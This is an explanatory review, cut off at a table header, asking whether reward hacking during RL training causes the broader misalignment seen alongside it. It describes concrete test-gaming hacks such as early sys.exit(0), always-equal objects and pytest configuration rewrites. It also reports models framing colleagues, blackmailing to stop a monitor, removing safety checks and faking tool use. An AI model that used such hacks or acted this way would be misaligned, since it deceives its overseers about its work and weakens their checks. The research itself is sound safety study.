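# Does reward hacking cause the misalignment that appears alongside it in training?

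## What is claimed when reward hacking is said to cause misalignment?

Reward hacking is when a machine-learning model gets a high score from its training process without doing the task as its developers intended. For instance, a model that has to write working software may find a way to make the tests pass while the software does not work. Since 2025 several research groups have reported that some language models that learn to cheat in this way also begin to deceive people, sabotage safety measures or help malicious users in situations that have nothing to do with code. Misalignment here means such harmful or deceptive behaviour in scenarios other than the tasks the model trained on. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad misalignment. The causal question is whether the cheating produces the other misbehaviour or only appears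 in the same training runs.

### How a coding model learns to cheat

Developers build a language model in stages. It first learns from a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate a fixed set of written examples, such as questions with good answers, which spell out the desired behaviour word for word. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The only feedback on each attempt is its numerical score.

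An RL run is a series of small updates called steps. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used 50 steps, each with 40 coding tasks and eight attempts at each task. That made 16,000 attempts over the 50 steps, and the model could call tools up to 32 times per attempt.

The simplest hack on such tasks is a single command, sys.exit(0). *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a program that calls it before any test assertion runs. An assertion is a line that stops the program with an error if the answer is wrong. When a program ends, it returns an exit code, a number that is zero if nothing went wrong, and a simple checker checks only that number. Calling sys.exit(0) ends the program immediately with an exit code of zero, so the checker records a pass even though no assertion has run.

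Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, turns a hack found by chance into a habit by comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard problem are honest and fail, scoring 0, and the eighth exits early and scores 1. The group average is 1/8, so the early exit is 7/8 above average and the failures are 1/8 below. The update makes the early exit more likely and the honest attempts slightly less likely. Some steps later half the group exits early, and then all of it does. Every attempt now scores 1, which equals the average, so the task produces no further updates. Jose and Stastny's hacking runs followed this pattern and reached a hack rate of nearly 100%. Hacking was easy to learn in these runs because the 103 problems had deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program fails, and the instructions to the model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, hinted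 at the hacks.

During a training run, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, to test later. Hack onset is the point at which the rate of hacking begins to climb. Chance affects when, or whether, onset occurs, because the model samples its attempts at random. A seed is the number that initializes the random draws, and two runs with the same recipe but different seeds can turn out differently.

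### How researchers score misalignment

The test scenarios are unrelated to the training tasks. In Frame Colleague, one of those Jose and Stastny use, the model works as a trading assistant. According to emails, the firm's board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager is found to have broken securities rules, and the model could invent such a violation. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to switch on a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. The researchers collect 100 samples of each scenario, and a second language model flags the bad ones.

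Whether reward hacking appears to have wider effects can depend on the test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counts the answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. The OpenAI team studied a model of the o3-mini family that hacked its unit tests around 80% of the time by the end of training. It scored 0% on the 44 prompts. But it was more likely than a counterpart trained under a stricter grader to answer confidently when a question needed tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of efficiency.

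### Where the dispute began

The dispute goes back to a study that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2025. In that study, models that discovered hacks during RL on coding tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated evaluations, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, add that the misalignment was strong and consistent, and that it included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. They list three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, more diverse safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable.

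Prevention is the remedy that gives the most direct evidence about cause, since misalignment seems to disappear when the hacking does. But the reproduction produced reliable hacking and only patchy misalignment, and Yudelson and Ivanov saw frequent hacking with almost no misalignment. Other researchers state the link outright. The OpenAI team titled an appendix "Reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviors", and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, write that shortcuts can "generalize into broader forms of misalignment". Jose and Stastny are more careful about their training curves, writing that hack onset "correlates with" a rise in misalignment.

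### The claim as a comparison

The claim that reward hacking causes misalignment means here that the same model, trained the same way but without hacking, would have been less misaligned. This follows the standard reading of "causes", whose basic idea, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), is that if the one event had not occurred, the other would not have occurred either. Philosophers have found many problems with this simple version, but it is good enough for stating the claim here.

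Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives the numerical form that medicine uses. Take an individual *i* who receives treatment *t*, and ask what outcome *Y* the same individual would have had, at the same time, under an alternative *c*. The effect is the difference:

$$Y_{i,t} - Y_{i,c}$$

For reward hacking, *i* is a model at the start of RL, *t* is RL with hacking, *c* is RL without it, and *Y* is the misalignment score at the end of RL.

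A doctor can observe only one of the two outcomes, because a patient cannot both take the drug and not take it. AI researchers can train copies of the same starting model under both conditions, so the models do not differ before training. The results still depend partly on chance, however. Golechha and colleagues trained the open model Olmo-7B twice with the same recipe and different seeds, and the two resulting reward-hacking models framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. A single pair of runs, one hacking and one not, could easily differ that much by chance.

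So the thing to estimate is an average effect over several runs, and each run counts once, however many test answers it supplies. A thousand answers from one model measure that model precisely but give little information about what the next run would produce. Jose and Stastny had five runs per condition in one part of their study and four in the other. Nine runs can be divided into a group of five and a group of four in 126 ways. The strongest result such a comparison can yield, in which every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other, therefore has a 1 in 126 probability of arising by chance, about 0.008.

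The alternative *c* must be specified as carefully as the treatment. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, which can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Likewise, "without hacking" could mean training on the same tasks with the loophole closed, training on ordinary coding tasks, or no RL at all, and the effect of hacking can differ depending on which is meant.

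If hacking and misalignment both rise during RL, comparing the model only with its earlier self can't separate the effect of hacking from the effects of everything else that RL changed. Khursheed and colleagues ran a control that illustrates the problem. They took two versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which they had previously trained to follow a written constitution, and trained them for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing. The grader restored the original tests before scoring, so editing the tests earned nothing. On a test of honesty under pressure, lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other, while hacking on held-out bug-fixing tasks fell below its starting rate in both. Each control was a single run, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, if the training tasks had been hackable, lying and hacking would have risen together,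 and most readers would have blamed the hacking.

Reward hacking and misalignment can rise together during training even if the hacking doesn't cause the misalignment. A third factor may increase both, or a misaligned disposition may come first and produce the hacking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that RL can also amplify a trait that merely accompanies rewarded behaviour.

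### Four things that "hacking" can mean

"Without hacking" is also ambiguous, because "hacking" can refer to at least four possible causes, and an experiment can change one while leaving another in place.

In an exploitable training environment, a cheat exists and would be rewarded, but the model may never find it. Golechha and colleagues taught four models about the hacks from documents, then trained them on the same exploitable tasks. The two Olmo models reliably learned to cheat, and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Experimenters can control the environment directly by leaving the loophole open or patching it.

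Experimenters cannot directly set whether a model hacks, because hacking is the model's own behaviour. They can make it more or less likely by changing the environment, the scoring or the instructions. They can also write hacks and train a model to imitate them by SFT, as the OpenAI team did with 6,000 synthetic coding answers that modified, skipped or hardcoded the tests. A model trained this way has copied hacks without having found one that earned reward.

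Being rewarded for hacks is another separate possible cause. During RL, an attempt changes the model only through the update that follows its score, so rewarding a hack and penalizing it push the model in opposite directions. Researchers control the scoring, but only as well as they can detect hacks. OpenAI compared two o3-mini models trained on the same programming tasks. The key difference was that the grader in one run failed to catch changes to the unit tests.

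A model can learn about hacks without cheating. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), researchers train a model on invented documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, to give it knowledge before RL begins. Golechha and colleagues used about 70,000 documents that described the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned those hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the malign generalisation score (MGS), the average misalignment rate over a set of test scenarios, before any RL. In those two cases, comparing the model that learned to hack during RL with the original model would attribute to hacking some misalignment that the documents had already caused. To avoid this, the comparison has to start from the model already trained on the documents, or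 use a control model trained on them too.

Experimenters can directly change the environment, the scoring and what the model knows, but they can change the hacking itself only indirectly. How much they learn depends on which of these they change. The paper *How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention* illustrates the same problem with the London cholera outbreak of 1854. The physician John Snow stopped people from drinking at a contaminated pump, which showed that the water was the source but not what in the water made them ill. Boiling the water would have changed only the harmful component, and people could have kept drinking it. Patching a loophole is like closing the pump, because it removes both successful hacks and the reward for them. Leaving the loophole open but withholding the reward is closer to boiling the water.

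### Sufficient, necessary and joint causes

A clean comparison would still leave open what kind of cause hacking is. A sufficient cause always produces its effect, and a necessary cause is one without which the effect never occurs. Many causes are neither, and work only in combination with other conditions. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, give phenylketonuria as an example of causes combining. This disease, which involves intellectual disability, occurs only in people who have certain genes and eat a diet high in phenylalanine. Because nearly everyone eats such a diet, the disease looks entirely genetic, but changing the diet prevents it.

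Hacking could look sufficient for the same misleading reason. If a laboratory trains one family of models on one kind of task after one set of documents, it could mistake the effects of those conditions for effects of hacking alone. Yudelson and Ivanov changed several of them. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on a wider range of hackable tasks and gave them no documents about hacks. Both models hacked often, and GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the program that ran the tests, with a dummy that always reported success. Misalignment stayed near zero, so hacking is not sufficient. Jose and Stastny's inoculated runs suggest the same within a single model and environment, since those models hacked and still scored about as well as models that never hacked.

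Hacking is also not necessary for emergent misalignment in general. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank.

None of this refutes the counterfactual claim, which is only that particular runs would have turned out better without the hacking. Höfler points out that a cause in this sense may need other factors and may act through an intermediate step, or mediator. He adds that effects of different sizes in different populations do not imply different mechanisms, because the populations may differ in some hidden condition. Strong misalignment at Anthropic, patchy misalignment at the UK institute and almost none in Yudelson and Ivanov's runs could therefore all come from hacking combined with other conditions that were present in some places and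 missing in others. Preventing the hacking would then prevent the misalignment even though hacking was only part of the cause, just as a change of diet prevents a disease that also requires certain genes. The weakness of this reading is that any null result can be attributed to a missing condition. Testing it would require naming that condition, adding it to a run like Yudelson and Ivanov's, and checking whether misalignment appears.

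## What else could make hacking and misalignment rise together?

At least five other explanations could account for hacking and misalignment rising together during training. RL may erode good behaviour regardless of the tasks. A habit of reasoning about the grader, the program that scores the attempts, may lead to both. A misaligned disposition may come first and lead the model to hack. What the model learned about hacks before RL may already have changed it. Or malicious reasoning may become more common because it happens to accompany the attempts that earn reward.

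These explanations make different predictions about when misalignment should rise and about what would happen if the same run were repeated with the exploit closed.

| Explanation | When misalignment rises | With the exploit closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking causes misalignment | After hack onset | Stays low |
| Drift from any long RL run | Slowly from the first steps, with or without hacks | Rises about as much |
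| Common cause: reasoning about the grader | As that reasoning spreads, possibly before hack onset | Still rises, if the reasoning pays on other tasks |
| Reverse causation | Before hack onset | Is there anyway |
| Hack knowledge | When the model learns about hacks, before RL | Is there anyway |
| Hitchhiking trait | As the behaviour that carries it spreads | Stays low if only hacks carry it |

Several of these explanations could apply in the same run. Closing the exploit also can't distinguish hacking that directly causes misalignment from a misaligned trait that gets reinforced because it occurs alongside hacks, since both predict a low misalignment score.

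### Drift and hack knowledge

SFT teaches a model to be honest with users and to refuse dangerous requests. RL on coding tasks then changes the same network over thousands of attempts, and because the score depends only on the tests, it doesn't correct an update that happens to make the model a little less honest elsewhere. Misalignment could rise gradually in any long run through this kind of drift, as lying did in Khursheed and colleagues' bug-fixing control. A sharp rise in misalignment at hack onset would count against drift. A rise in one particular kind of misbehaviour would too, since drift doesn't explain why a model would become malicious instead of merely worse.

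Knowledge of hacks matters in studies that use synthetic document fine-tuning. This training alone made two of the UK AI Security Institute's four models more misaligned. One plausible reason is that most writing about reward hacking describes AI systems that go wrong. A model trained on such documents learns how to exit a test early, and it may also learn to associate doing so with misaligned AI.

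*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar problem. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to use documents to teach models what graders reward and then see how the models responded. If the documents had shown AI models adopting a rewarded behaviour, the model under test could have imitated them. So the researchers checked by hand the description of the invented world behind each set of documents, and kept the text to what graders and other parties prefer. Documents that describe hacks could be written with the same care. If the associations cause the harm, a neutral description of the same exploit should do less harm.

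### Motivations that RL can select

The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the common-cause explanation more specific. It treats a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that make some actions more likely. RL strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. Some patterns are motivations in the limited sense that they favour whatever actions the model expects to lead to a certain result.

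The essay presents this as a causal graph for a coding agent. The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score it gets from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. Those two add up to the reward. The reward determines how much influence the pattern has after deployment, and that influence affects what happens in the world. To predict whether RL will strengthen a motivation, one can find its target on the graph and check whether pursuing it also raises the reward.

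RL can strengthen a motivation whose target does not cause reward. Suppose a model is motivated to increase the reward number stored in its log files. Editing the log would not increase its reward, because training does not use the log. But if passing the tests is the best available way to raise the logged number, doing so also raises the real reward, and RL strengthens the motivation. The essay's short version is "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

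On this graph, the motivation developers intend, to write correct code, is at a disadvantage whenever the tests contain mistakes, because a model that also passes the faulty tests scores higher. Three kinds of motivation do better. A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself. A schemer aims at something after deployment, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to get there. A "kludge" is a bundle of narrow motivations, for example one for passing faulty tests that has an effect only when such tests are present.

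All three could produce the same hacks during training, but the causal link between hacking and misalignment differs among them. With a kludge, behaviour on unrelated questions depends on which motivations are in the bundle. Some bundles would lead a model to seize power if it had the chance, and others would change little outside training. In a reward-seeker, one growing motivation causes both the hacks and the misbehaviour elsewhere, so patching the loophole would remove the hacks but leave the motivation. In a schemer, the causation is reversed, because the misaligned goal exists before the hacks and produces them.

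Reverse causation may also occur without scheming, if a model is simply more willing to try disreputable solutions. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how the properties a model has before RL affect what RL amplifies, and one of its themes is that the rich get richer. A small difference at the start could matter a lot because RL can only reinforce a hack that the model tries. In a run with 320 attempts per step for 50 steps, the size that Khursheed and colleagues used, a model that tries the exploit once in 100 attempts will produce about three hacks in the first step. A model that tries it once in 10,000 attempts will produce one about every 31 steps, and has a one in five chance of finishing the run without hacking. If willingness to cheat goes with willingness to deceive, then the models that learn to hack will mostly be the ones that were already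 more willing to deceive. According to the behavioral selection essay, many current models probably finish RL without learning certain hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

A common cause and reverse causation both allow misalignment to appear before hacking takes off, so checkpoints from before hack onset bear on both.

### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 run

Whether RL strengthens a motivation to please the grader is hard to test, because a model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the model believes about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs.

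They take two copies of the same model and train them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader likes Python code written with list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, the measure is the gap

$$R(\text{grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops}) - R(\text{grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions})$$

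A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference. Every set has to name a rival party because, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it. A tendency to please users would then have looked like a tendency to please the grader. The researchers checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, having trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the party that each copy had been trained to please.

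They then applied it to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a run that trained for capabilities without safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two checkpoints.

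A wider set of 14 coding evaluations, which measured harmless style choices, showed the same upward trend, though its strength varied between evaluations. The gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law. This is evidence against pure drift, because if long RL had just made the model easier to sway, documents about any party should have swayed it more. But all the checkpoints come from a single run of a single model, so we can't tell how much another o3 run would have differed.

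The result makes a growing habit of following the grader a serious candidate for the common cause. One difficulty is that hacking also increases reward-seeking. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack shifted an average of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Hacking could therefore cause misalignment by increasing reward-seeking, which would make reward-seeking a mediator rather than a common cause. The o3 run doesn't show whether hacking or reward-seeking came first, because its early checkpoints were already looking for the grader's files. On some evaluations, both early and late checkpoints did this in up to a third of samples.

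The other difficulty is that reward-seeking can lead to good or bad behaviour, depending on what the model expects to be rewarded. The late o3 checkpoint lied to finish its task when it expected reward for finishing, but almost always kept its promise when it expected reward for honesty. A reward-seeker might even do very well on misalignment tests if it guesses that the testers want good behaviour. Reward-seeking is therefore a good explanation of false claims of success or broken promises under pressure, but a poorer one of blackmail or malicious advice, which no grader in a coding environment would seem to reward.

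It is also unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, meaning RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its training may not have been diverse enough. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate. The behavioral selection essay explains this informally by noting that a narrow habit doesn't help in an unfamiliar environment, while a general motivation to find out what scores well still works. However, this explanation for the Olmo result is a guess, and nobody has yet tested it by varying the diversity of a full-scale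 run.

### How an unrewarded trait spreads

The hitchhiking explanation requires only a correlation, not a motivation. Soubki and colleagues describe it with the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In the RL version, a model's possible outputs replace the animals and a training step replaces a generation.

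Let $\Pr_t(x,a)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ with output $a$ at step $t$. Let $s_t(x,a)$ be a score for how much of the trait that output shows, for instance 1 if the reasoning is malicious and 0 if it isn't. The trait level is the average score:

$$T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\, s_t(x,a)$$

Now let $w$ be how much more likely the output becomes after the step, so that $w = \Pr_{t+1}/\Pr_t$. An output with $w = 2$ has doubled in probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, the average of $w$ is exactly 1. (This assumes that the step does not make any output possible that was impossible before.)

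The new trait level is an average over the new probabilities, and multiplying by $w$ turns it into an average over the old ones:

$$T_{t+1} = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_{t+1}\, s_{t+1} = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_t\, w\, s_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}_t[w\, s_{t+1}]$$

Write the new score as the old score plus its change, $s_{t+1} = s_t + \Delta s$, and subtract the old trait level:

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}_t[w\, s_t] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] + \mathbb{E}_t[w\, \Delta s]$$

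Since $\mathbb{E}_t[w] = 1$, the second term equals $\mathbb{E}_t[w]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$. The first two terms together are then, by definition, a covariance:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}_t(w, s_t) + \mathbb{E}_t[w\, \Delta s]$$

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when the outputs that gain probability also tend to have the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same output. For a trait that can be judged from the text alone, transmission is zero, because a malicious answer is malicious whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can be nonzero for internal traits, such as the activity of a feature inside the network, because the same text may produce different activity after an update.

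The reward does not appear in the equation and acts only through $w$, so a trait can become more common without being rewarded. Suppose 100 outputs include 20 hacks and 80 honest attempts. Malicious reasoning appears in 10 of the hacks and 4 of the honest attempts, and the grader ignores it. A training step doubles the weight of every hack and multiplies the weight of every honest attempt by 0.75.

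| Output | Before | $w$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, malicious reasoning | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Hack, no malicious reasoning | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest, malicious reasoning | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Honest, no malicious reasoning | 76 | 0.75 | 57 |
| Total | 100 | | 100 |

Malicious reasoning rises from 14% of outputs to 23%. This 9-point increase equals the covariance of $w$ and $s$. The average of $w \times s$ is $(10 \times 2 + 4 \times 0.75)/100 = 0.23$, and the averages of $w$ and $s$ are 1 and 0.14, so the covariance is $0.23 - 1 \times 0.14 = 0.09$.

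However, the share of hacks with malicious reasoning is still half after the step, because hacks with and without it both doubled. If later steps also increased both kinds by the same factor, malicious reasoning would level off at 50% of outputs once every output was a hack.

The outcome depends on how many of the hacks involved malicious reasoning at the start. If only one of the 20 had, the rate would have been 5% among both hacks and honest attempts, and the same step would have left the overall rate at 5%. If none had, the overall rate would have fallen from 4% to 3%. So two models could learn the same exploit at the same speed while only one became more malicious.

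In this example, hacking is the cause in the counterfactual sense, since malicious reasoning would not have risen if the hacks had earned nothing. But malicious reasoning rises only because it accompanies rewarded hacks, and the two can in principle be separated. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of any output that shows an unwanted trait. Suppose such a penalty held malicious hacks to a weight of 0.75, the same as honest attempts, while the 10 other hacks grew by a factor of 3.25. Hacks would still go from 20% to 40% of outputs, as before, but malicious reasoning would fall from 14% to 10.5%. If hacking itself makes a model malicious, misalignment should still appear in such a run.

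Training can also reinforce a trait that appears in honest solutions. If the honest solutions that pass are the ones in which the model ignores inconvenient instructions, training will make ignoring instructions more common even in a run with no hacks.

### Three experiments with hitchhiking traits

Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea in a setting small enough to calculate exactly. Their simulated policy was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and it initially chose every action with equal probability. Each prompt-action pair had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of reward, and a trait that had no effect on reward. The researchers set the correlation between quality and trait. They trained the policy with GRPO for 2,000 updates of 64 prompts and eight actions, and repeated the training with five seeds.

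The reward curve was necessarily the same in every setting. Although only reward was optimised, the trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. A trait that no action displayed could not increase, even if it would have been useful. Quality is a common cause of both the reward and the trait here, and the trait does not affect the reward.

The second experiment used a real but very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It answered arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 by choosing from four options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint attributed to a user. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Every condition had three seeds and ran for 100 updates, each using 16 questions with eight responses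 per question.

The researchers measured how far a model followed hints by asking it 512 separate questions, each with two different wrong hints in turn. The score was how much more often the model chose a given wrong answer when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to another wrong answer. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. With 10% or 25% correct hints, or none, the score stayed near 0. The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

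The gap between 25% and 50% makes sense. With four options, copying a hint that is correct 25% of the time earns no more reward than random guessing, while copying one that is correct half the time earns twice as much. So unlike the tabular trait, copying hints was itself a way to get reward, even though the reward function never mentioned hints. A model that copies the right answer has not done the sum, so following hints is closer to a shortcut, or even a small reward hack, than to malicious reasoning that merely appears alongside a hack. The tabular experiment is the better demonstration of hitchhiking, but it contains no language model.

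The close match between the Price equation and the measurements is also not evidence that hitchhiking explains any particular case of misalignment. The equation is an identity, so it has to hold given the probabilities before and after a step. The match is still useful because it confirms that a manageable number of samples is enough to estimate the equation's terms for a language model.

A third experiment tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a larger model, during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened by about the third to fifth update, while the model's accuracy kept improving. If malicious reasoning followed the same pattern, it could spread and level off early in a run, and comparing widely spaced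 checkpoints would not show how that happened.

### From coding tasks to unrelated questions

Calculating $w$ requires the model from after the step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened and does not predict the next one, as Soubki and colleagues note.

The equation has a more serious limit for emergent misalignment. It describes a change on one given set of prompts. In the worked example, those prompts are coding tasks, and the malicious reasoning is about them. We need to explain why a model trained on code later gives malicious answers to someone who asks for quick ways to make money. Applying the equation to such questions only restates the observation. If malicious answers to them have become more common, then $w$ was above average for malicious answers, and the covariance is positive. The model was not trained on those questions, and the equation does not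 explain why an update on code made malicious answers to them more likely.

The most likely link between hacking and misalignment is that the network uses some of the same internal machinery for both. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes one version of this. It describes "motivations" as high-level features that sit between the input and the choice of words and stay much the same across environments. It hypothesizes that RL reinforces both the rewarded output and whatever motivations were active when the model produced it. A hack reached through malicious reasoning would then strengthen a feature that the model also uses when it gives financial advice, whereas a hack reached through a belief that the tests were broken would strengthen something else. The case for this hypothesis is mainly theoretical so far, but the hypothesis goes beyond the Price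 equation by predicting that the reasoning behind the first successful hacks will affect answers in settings where hacking is impossible.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who have tested it on several RL pipelines and models, argue that discussion of why traits change during RL relies mostly on qualitative arguments, with no common measurements to decide between them. That criticism fits the dispute about reward hacking, in which drift, reward-seeking and hitchhiking can each be made to fit the same joint rise in hacking and misalignment. If a method like this can measure how much of a rise in deception came from the reward for hacks and how much from other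 pressures, it would provide evidence from a single run. The usual approach is to train a second model with the exploit closed and compare the two.

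## What does a run in which hacking cannot pay show?

The simplest way to measure how much hacking adds to misalignment is to train the model again with the exploit closed. In this hack-blocked control, experimenters start from the same saved model and use the same tasks, algorithm and number of steps, but patch the environment or tighten the grader so that the exploit gets no reward. They then run the same misalignment tests on both final models and subtract one score from the other.

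Subtracting one run's results from the other's removes the effect of anything the two runs share. If documents about hacks made the starting model more misaligned, they did so for both runs. Ordinary drift also cancels if it is equal in both. The remaining difference is the total effect of rewarding hacks, which includes the hacks themselves, the honest skills that the model never needed to learn, and any change in its answers to unrelated questions.

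### Closing the exploit

It is hard to close an exploit completely. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaky grader and a strict one for the same coding tasks. The leaky grader runs pytest, a standard Python testing program, in the folder where the model saves its files. The model's program can beat this grader by exiting early with a success code or by returning an object that makes any comparison with it come out true. The model can also save a configuration file that pytest loads automatically and that relabels failed tests as passed.

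The strict grader doesn't use pytest, so the configuration file never loads. The grader loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function directly, converts the returned value to text and compares it with the expected answer. A program that exits early fails because it returns nothing, and an always-equal object fails because its text doesn't match the answer.

Hu and colleagues trained their models on the leaky grader and used the strict one only to audit them, but the audit revealed two problems that could also affect a hack-blocked control. Their two Qwen models passed the strict grader some of the time, mainly by hardcoding the expected answers. A control model trained on this grader could therefore still learn to cheat, and the difference between the two runs would be too small. The strict grader can also fail a submission for reasons unrelated to the hacks, so a tighter grader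 may make honest work harder as well. A control is only convincing if the experimenters report how often its model hacked.

Not every run with an open loophole uses it. Golechha and colleagues started eight runs from document-trained models, two for each of four models, and only the four Olmo runs learned to hack. Comparing all eight runs with their controls would estimate the effect of leaving the loophole open. Comparing only the four that hacked comes closer to estimating the effect of hacking, and this is fair here because every Olmo run hacked. If one Olmo seed had hacked and the other had not, dropping the one that didn't would have been a mistake, because whatever made the first run hack might also have made it more misaligned.

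Medical trials have the same trouble with patients who don't take their pills. The usual repair keeps every participant and divides by the share who took the treatment:

$$\text{effect of hacking} = \frac{\text{effect of the loophole}}{\text{share of runs that hack}}$$

If an open loophole raises misalignment by 3 points on average and half of the runs hack, the effect on the runs that hack is 3 / 0.5 = 6 points. This calculation assumes that control runs never hack and that a loophole does not raise misalignment in runs that don't use it. Jose and Stastny saw no rise in misalignment in the runs that never learned to hack, which fits the second assumption.

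### OpenAI's o3-mini pair

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a control of this kind with two o3-mini models, using a stricter grader instead of a patched environment. The model trained with the weak grader ended up hacking around 80% of the time, and the one trained with the stricter grader attempted hacks near 0% of the time. The researchers tested both at the same training step, so a longer run can't explain the difference.

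Both models scored 0% on the 44 prompts that test for malicious answers. The researchers then ran three more tests because they suspected hacking might have subtler effects. The hacking model did substantially worse than its counterpart on tool deception (confidently giving answers that would require tools it lacks) and oversight sabotage (removing safety checks). It did not do worse on the third test, which counts invented facts in answers about events after the model's training data ends.

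Invented facts did not increase, as they should have if the weak grader had just made the model sloppier or more willing to bluff. The two behaviours that did increase resemble the hack. A model that answers as if it had used a tool is faking a result, much as it does when it edits a test, and deleting a safety check to run faster is similar to disabling a checker to score higher. This is decent evidence that rewarding hacks spreads a habit of faking success and removing checks, at least to similar situations, but not that hacking makes a model malicious.

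Even the narrower effect calls for caution, because each condition had one run. The researchers also chose the three extra tests after the main one had shown no effect, and they chose tool deception partly because other researchers already suspected that reward hacking had contributed to it in an early version of o3. Some of the gap comes from the strictly graded model, which improved on both tests during training while the hacking model got worse. The strict grader may therefore have taught honesty in addition to the weak grader teaching deception, and subtracting one model's score from the other's can't separate the two effects.

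### The UK reproduction and its baselines

Golechha and colleagues ran controls, which they call no-hack baselines, in two settings. The controls use the same RL with the hacks disabled, so only a real solution can pass. In the prompted setting, the instructions describe the hacks and ask the model not to use them. In the SDF setting, the model learns about the hacks from invented documents, and the instructions don't mention them.

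The table gives the malign generalisation score (MGS) of every SDF run that learned to hack, and of the four prompted runs that the researchers list as the most misaligned. It also shows Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, the two scenarios that account for most of the score.

| Setting | Model | KL penalty | MGS | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
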